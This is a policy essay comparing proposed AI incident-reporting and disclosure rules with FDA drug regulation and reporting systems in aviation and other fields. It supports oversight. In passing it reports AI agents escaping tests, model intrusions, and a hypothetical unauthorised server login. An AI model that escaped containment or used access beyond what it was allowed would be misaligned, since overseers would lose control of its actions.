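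Racing is harder to control because rivals can learn from even a vague announcement that something is possible. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid the same result. But secrecy can also encourage racing, because a company that cannot see how far ahead its rivals are may assume the worst. OpenAI published its curve on 22 November, and Anthropic published its own within two weeks. One exchange is weak evidence, but here disclosure led to more disclosure, and the two companies could not have agreed on a limit without that information.

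A confidential notice may leak. If 40 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 33%. Rivals and investors could then learn of the capability while the public got no reliable account of the danger. The developer should file a short public statement with its notice, ready to publish if the news leaks. Leaks of technical details would be more serious. An AI Office file of new scaling laws and architectures would be worth stealing, and Larsen and colleagues warn of a similar danger with pacing limits, under which developers would accumulate methods they had discovered but not used. Early notices should therefore describe what a model can do without explaining how the developer achieved it.

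The easiest way to abuse the test is to present hype as a warning. A developer that had to verify its advertisements but not its warnings could announce that its model was frighteningly good at hacking, and customers might conclude that the model was good at other things too. Critics already had this suspicion in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might misuse it. They accused the company of exaggerating. OpenAI released the model that November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far. Caution may still have been right, since waiting nine months did little harm and nobody knew how other people would use the model.

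Regulators would do better to look at what the developer gives up than to guess at its motives, since guessing won't settle such arguments. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha describes the familiar charge that Amodei writes about danger to protect his company's market position, but rejects it and sees a genuine sense of obligation. Another reader of Amodei's essay could conclude the opposite.

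Suppose a false warning would bring in $30 million of extra sales. If issuing a warning also requires the developer to restrict the model, at a cost of $50 million, the false warning loses it $20 million. A developer whose model is a real danger should restrict it anyway. The restriction has to be costly to deter false warnings, so it should cover something the developer was already using, as OpenAI's partial pause on Astra did, because delaying a product that wasn't ready costs nothing. Developers should also have to keep the capability out of sales material and investor presentations until outsiders have checked it, even if they have already mentioned it in a public warning.

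If every notice states how likely the danger is, regulators could also check these estimates against what happens. About one in five of the dangers marked 20% should turn out to be real. If a company sent ten notices marked 80% and only two proved correct, it would almost certainly have been exaggerating, because an honest and accurate forecaster would do that badly less than once in 10,000 times. But serious notices should be rare. A developer that sent three a year would take more than three years to build up such a record, and it could profit from a good deal of hype in the meantime.

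## What drug regulation shows about unequal rules

US drug companies have worked under unequal rules for decades, while AI developers have only recently had to meet reporting deadlines. Drug companies must report suspected harms early but may not advertise a drug as effective until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Researchers have measured how well parts of this system work, with mixed results.

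### Early reports of harm

A company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases. The first involves 20 to 80 people, the second up to several hundred and the third several hundred to several thousand, according to the federal regulation *Investigational New Drug Application* (eCFR). Throughout, the company must tell the FDA and the doctors running the trials about suspected reactions that are both serious and unexpected.

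The eCFR's *IND safety reporting* sets the evidence threshold at a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the reaction, which it defines as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship". A single case is enough if the event, such as liver injury, is rare and strongly associated with drugs. A common event needs a comparison between groups. One heart attack in a trial of elderly patients is weak evidence, but if 12 of the 1,000 people on the drug have heart attacks and only 4 of the 1,000 on a placebo do, the company has something to report. If the drug had no effect, at least 12 of those 16 people would be in the drug group only about 4% of the time.

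The company has 15 days to report, starting when it determines that the event qualifies. It must notify the FDA of an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction within 7 days of first receiving the information, so it cannot extend this shorter deadline by taking longer to decide. New York's 72-hour deadline, by contrast, starts with the developer's own determination.

The reporting threshold falls further once a drug is on sale. Under the eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a company must report a serious, unexpected event within 15 days of first hearing of it, "whether or not considered drug related". The main exception is for events in follow-up studies, which the company must report this quickly only if it concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused them. Companies generally report other events quarterly for three years and annually after that. They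 must keep their records for ten years, and the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to report.

Trials are too small to find rare harms, which is one reason for collecting reports of harm so broadly once a drug is on the market. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 users, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of producing even one case.

### Late claims of benefit

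Since 1962, a company has had to show "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled trials that a drug works before the FDA will approve it. Until then, the company may not promote the drug as safe or effective. It may still publish its findings, even in the popular press, because the promotion rule exempts the exchange of scientific information. The rules also forbid a company from unduly prolonging a trial once it appears to have enough data to apply for approval, which puts some limit on how long good news can be delayed.

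The FDA enforces the promotion ban, usually by letter. *Déjà Vu All Over Again*, by the law firm AGG, describes a 2019 letter to a company whose website presented an unapproved brain cancer drug as safe and effective. Mondaq's *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast* discusses a more serious warning letter, which the FDA sent after a chief executive praised an unapproved drug in a video interview. An AI executive who praised an untested model in the same way would face no equivalent rule, only the general laws on advertising and fraud.

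The FDA accepts weaker proof of benefit for some drugs so that patients can get them sooner. Shepshelovich and Amir (2018), in *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials*, report that cancer drugs approved for a use without randomized trials were more likely to need later label changes for common side effects. This is a drawback, but some of those patients might have died waiting for a trial.

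### One antidepressant on both tracks

The FDA approved the antidepressant vilazodone, sold as Viibryd, in January 2011. Its makers had submitted seven trials that compared it with a placebo. The FDA judged two of them positive, and these appeared in journals in 2009 and 2011. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found no published reports of the other five, which were all negative. Those five had enrolled about 2,050 of the 2,927 participants, or 70%.

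The company could therefore publish a favourable trial in 2009 but had to wait until 2011 to advertise the result. The FDA saw all seven trials before it decided, while a doctor who relied on journals saw two successes and no failures. None of the five missing trials tested a fixed dose of 40 milligrams, the dose that succeeded in the other two, so they don't prove that vilazodone is useless. But a doctor considering a lower dose would have wanted to know about them.

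Companies must report harms much faster. In an invented case under today's rules, a company learns on Monday 1 March 2027 that a patient taking its antidepressant has life-threatening liver failure, which is not a known side effect. If the drug is still in trials, the company must notify the FDA by 8 March. If it decides on 3 March that the case qualifies for a safety report, it must send that report to the FDA and the trial doctors by 18 March. If the drug is already on sale, the company must report the case by 16 March, even if the patient's doctor blames something else. For vilazodone, reports on less urgent events would have been quarterly until January 2014 and annual after that.

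### What the journals left out

Vilazodone was not unusual. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 older antidepressants with what journals published about them.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
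|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs' apparent benefit over placebo was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and for individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. Companies also differed in what they published. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows that no fluoxetine trials were missing, compared with 60% of sertraline trials and 67% of bupropion trials.

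Turner's team could not tell whether companies had withheld the failures or journals had rejected them. Either way, the FDA's check on favorable claims protected its decision much better than the public record. AI could have the same problem if a regulator received every test result but the public saw only those developers chose to publish.

Reporting of antidepressant trials has since improved. For four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, Turner and colleagues found that all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones had been published in agreement with the FDA's verdict. Only about one in ten of the older negative trials had been. Journal articles still overstated the drugs' benefit, but by about half as much as before.

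In the time between the two groups of drugs, journals and lawmakers began requiring companies to register trials publicly and, from 2007, to report many of the results. The study can't show that these reforms caused the improvement, because it covered only four drugs and 30 trials, and the newer trials were also about three times as large. But registration takes little effort and would suit AI evaluations. A developer that had to register each major safety test before running it could not quietly drop the test or repeat it until the score improved.

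### Side effects that nobody reports

A company's 15 days start only when somebody tells it about a side effect, and most side effects are never reported. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% of side effects had not been reported. Among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

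These figures concern systems that rely mostly on doctors and other health workers to volunteer reports. They show that a strict deadline for the company achieves little when the information never reaches it, but they don't show that companies break the law. If 500,000 people take the drug that causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000, about 50 of them will develop it, and with 85% under-reporting only seven or eight cases will be reported. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, call under-reporting a major limitation of voluntary systems and cite earlier evidence that it depends heavily on what health workers know and think about reporting.

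A drug company cannot examine its customers for liver damage, but an AI developer can search its own models' logs for signs of harm, and a law can require it to. When a harm leaves no trace in the logs, such as a customer's bad decision made with a model's help, developers depend on other people to report it, much as drug companies do.

Drug law lets a distributor whose name is on the label either report serious events to the FDA itself or pass them to the drug's maker within five days. A business that sells an app built on another company's model could have the same choice. Such a business often hears of a problem first, because customers mostly complain to whoever sold them the product.

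### Reports that tell the regulator little

In trials, where companies must report suspicions, the FDA has had the opposite problem. Its *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements* (2010) tightened the definition of a reportable reaction because companies may have been reporting many events with little reason to blame the drug. The agency thought this "noise" could delay its discovery of real dangers. It also required prompt reports of some information that companies had not previously had to report quickly, such as clinical studies that suggest a significant risk.

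The new definition did not solve the problem. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), FDA staff audited 160 randomly chosen reports sent in 2015 to the office that handles drugs for cancer and blood diseases. Only 22 (14%) were informative. The office received an average of 17,686 reports a year between 2006 and 2014, and the number from each drug programme rose slightly after the rule changed.

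The 14% figure is well above the 5% that justifies a report when a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the low evidence threshold is not to blame. Many of these reports could not have given the FDA any new information. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) notes that more than half described side effects already listed in the drug's documents. The companies should not have sent those as urgent reports under any threshold for causation.

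The auditors named liability risk as one reason for the excess, along with unclear thresholds and rules that differ between countries. In cybersecurity, by contrast, fear of lawsuits led companies to write less down. This is probably because a cautious lawyer would advise a company to report everything when reporting is legally required and the threshold is vague, but to report nothing when reporting is optional.

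Sending each report to more readers also multiplies the work. If a report takes 15 minutes to read, one FDA official would need about 4,400 hours a year to read all 17,686, which is the work of two or three people. If each report also went to 50 trial doctors, they would spend another 221,000 hours, the work of about 125 people. A low reporting threshold creates much less work when one competent reader gets the reports first and passes on only the important ones.

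Early reports can be wrong as well as uninformative. *Study finds adverse reports inaccurate in cancer trials* (2009) describes a study that compared adverse event reports on a cancer drug with the patients' medical records and found that too many of the reports were incomplete or inaccurate. Drug companies have to investigate and send follow-up information, but California's incident law does not require this.

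In December 2025 the FDA announced new guidance for companies running trials alongside its *Investigator Responsibilities* (2025). The guidance revises the advice on comparing groups of patients, so that companies have less need to find out during a trial which patients are getting the drug and which are getting the placebo. The audit predates this guidance by ten years, so it does not show whether the reports have improved.

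### How a model differs from a pill

A vilazodone pill sold today contains the same active ingredient as one sold in 2011, so evidence about it accumulates. A frontier developer may replace its main model every few months. With a new model every four months, three years of quarterly reports, the period that follows a drug's approval, would cover nine models, and some of what people learned about the first would no longer apply to the ninth. To address this, an AI regulator could ask for more frequent reports after each major update, much as the FDA can restart quarterly reporting after it approves a major change to a drug.

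The definition of "unexpected" transfers better to AI, because it doesn't depend on what the company has grown used to. A drug event is unexpected if it isn't listed on the label or, during trials, usually in the investigator's brochure. An event is also unexpected if it is more severe than what is listed, as when liver tissue dies but the list mentions only raised liver enzymes. A warning that similar drugs cause a problem doesn't make that problem expected for this drug.

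AI developers could keep such a list in each model report. A model's first unauthorised login to another company's server would be reportable if the list said only that the model sometimes ignores formatting instructions, or that "AI agents may behave unpredictably". Developers would be tempted to list every imaginable failure, so a regulator would need the power to strike out entries that no test or incident supported.

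Approval is the hardest part of drug regulation to copy for AI. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use at stated doses, and each trial measures a particular outcome, such as the change in a depression score over several weeks. People use a general-purpose model for tax returns, love letters and computer security, and no trial could cover all of that. However, doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions it isn't approved for, even though the company may not advertise it for them. Similarly, a developer could let people use a model for almost anything but advertise it for radiology only after testing it for that use.

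Even then, the legal basis would be weaker. The ban on promoting drugs supports a ban on selling them, since a company generally cannot sell a drug without a licence, whereas an AI developer can sell its model without permission. A ban on advertising the model would therefore have no sales ban to support, and would be directly open to the free-speech objections to verification rules.

Developers also lack a control group when something goes wrong in the world. If a company's fraud losses double after it starts using an AI agent, the agent may be to blame, or the company may have attracted more skilled criminals. But developers can put the same model back in the same situation many times, whereas a drug company can't repeat a patient's first dose. Anthropic did this with its July intrusions, and the reruns overturned its first explanation. For incidents with good records, establishing the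 cause may therefore be easier in AI than in medicine.

The need for a licence also leads drug companies to disclose bad news. As Turner and colleagues explain, the FDA's files contain the failed trials because companies have to submit their mid-stage and late-stage trials to get a drug approved. A developer that reports a failed safety test to California gets nothing comparable in return, and the most it risks by hiding one is a fine of $1 million. So the two halves of the drug rule support each other, and an AI law that copied only the reporting half would probably get less candour than the FDA does. Buyers could supply some of the pressure if, for example, a government department refused to buy any model whose developer had not filed the results of all its registered tests.

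### Separating learning from punishment

Wei and Heim (2025) compared incident reporting in nine US fields in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They looked for common practices and did not measure which systems prevented the most harm, so their lessons are informed suggestions. They also left out whistleblowing and attacks on AI systems.

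A single system rarely serves both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. Industries therefore tend to have separate systems, in which mandatory reports of serious harm go to a regulator and voluntary reports often go to somebody who cannot punish the reporter. For example, the airline regulator has NASA run the confidential reporting system for pilots and other staff, and NASA has no power over airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has no regulatory power either, and companies take part in its investigations partly to get access to the findings.

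Keeping the two apart has another advantage. A regulator that receives many reports about the industry it oversees may seem to have failed, so it has some reason not to seek them. Governments that want their own AI developers to win have an even stronger reason.

Punishment can still be useful. Wei and Heim cite a study finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. As an example of a vague duty, they describe unclear federal requests to carmakers for documents about defects. The carmakers denied that the defects were related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same problem.

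Collecting reports from several kinds of people also seems to help across industries. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the regulator's database, which drew on at least ten sources besides its main one. That is far higher than the 6% for drug side effects in the median study, though collisions are easier to recognise than drug reactions. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, draw a similar conclusion from healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. They would combine mandatory, voluntary and public reports, and add an independent agency to investigate the worst cases.

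For AI, the voluntary channel would be most valuable for near misses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that in healthcare these can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events, and they note wide agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses. A developer could report serious incidents to a regulator under a deadline, and near misses to a separate body that kept the developer's name confidential.

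Confidentiality would be harder to maintain than in aviation. When one of many thousands of pilots reports landing on the wrong runway, removing the name and a few details is usually enough to hide who it was. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a report that an agent escaped from a particular kind of test might be enough to identify the company immediately. NASA's system avoids much of this problem by taking reports from individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, not just from airlines. An AI version could take reports from the engineers who watch the agents. The OpenAI team that noticed an escaped agent in May could then have reported it to someone outside the company.
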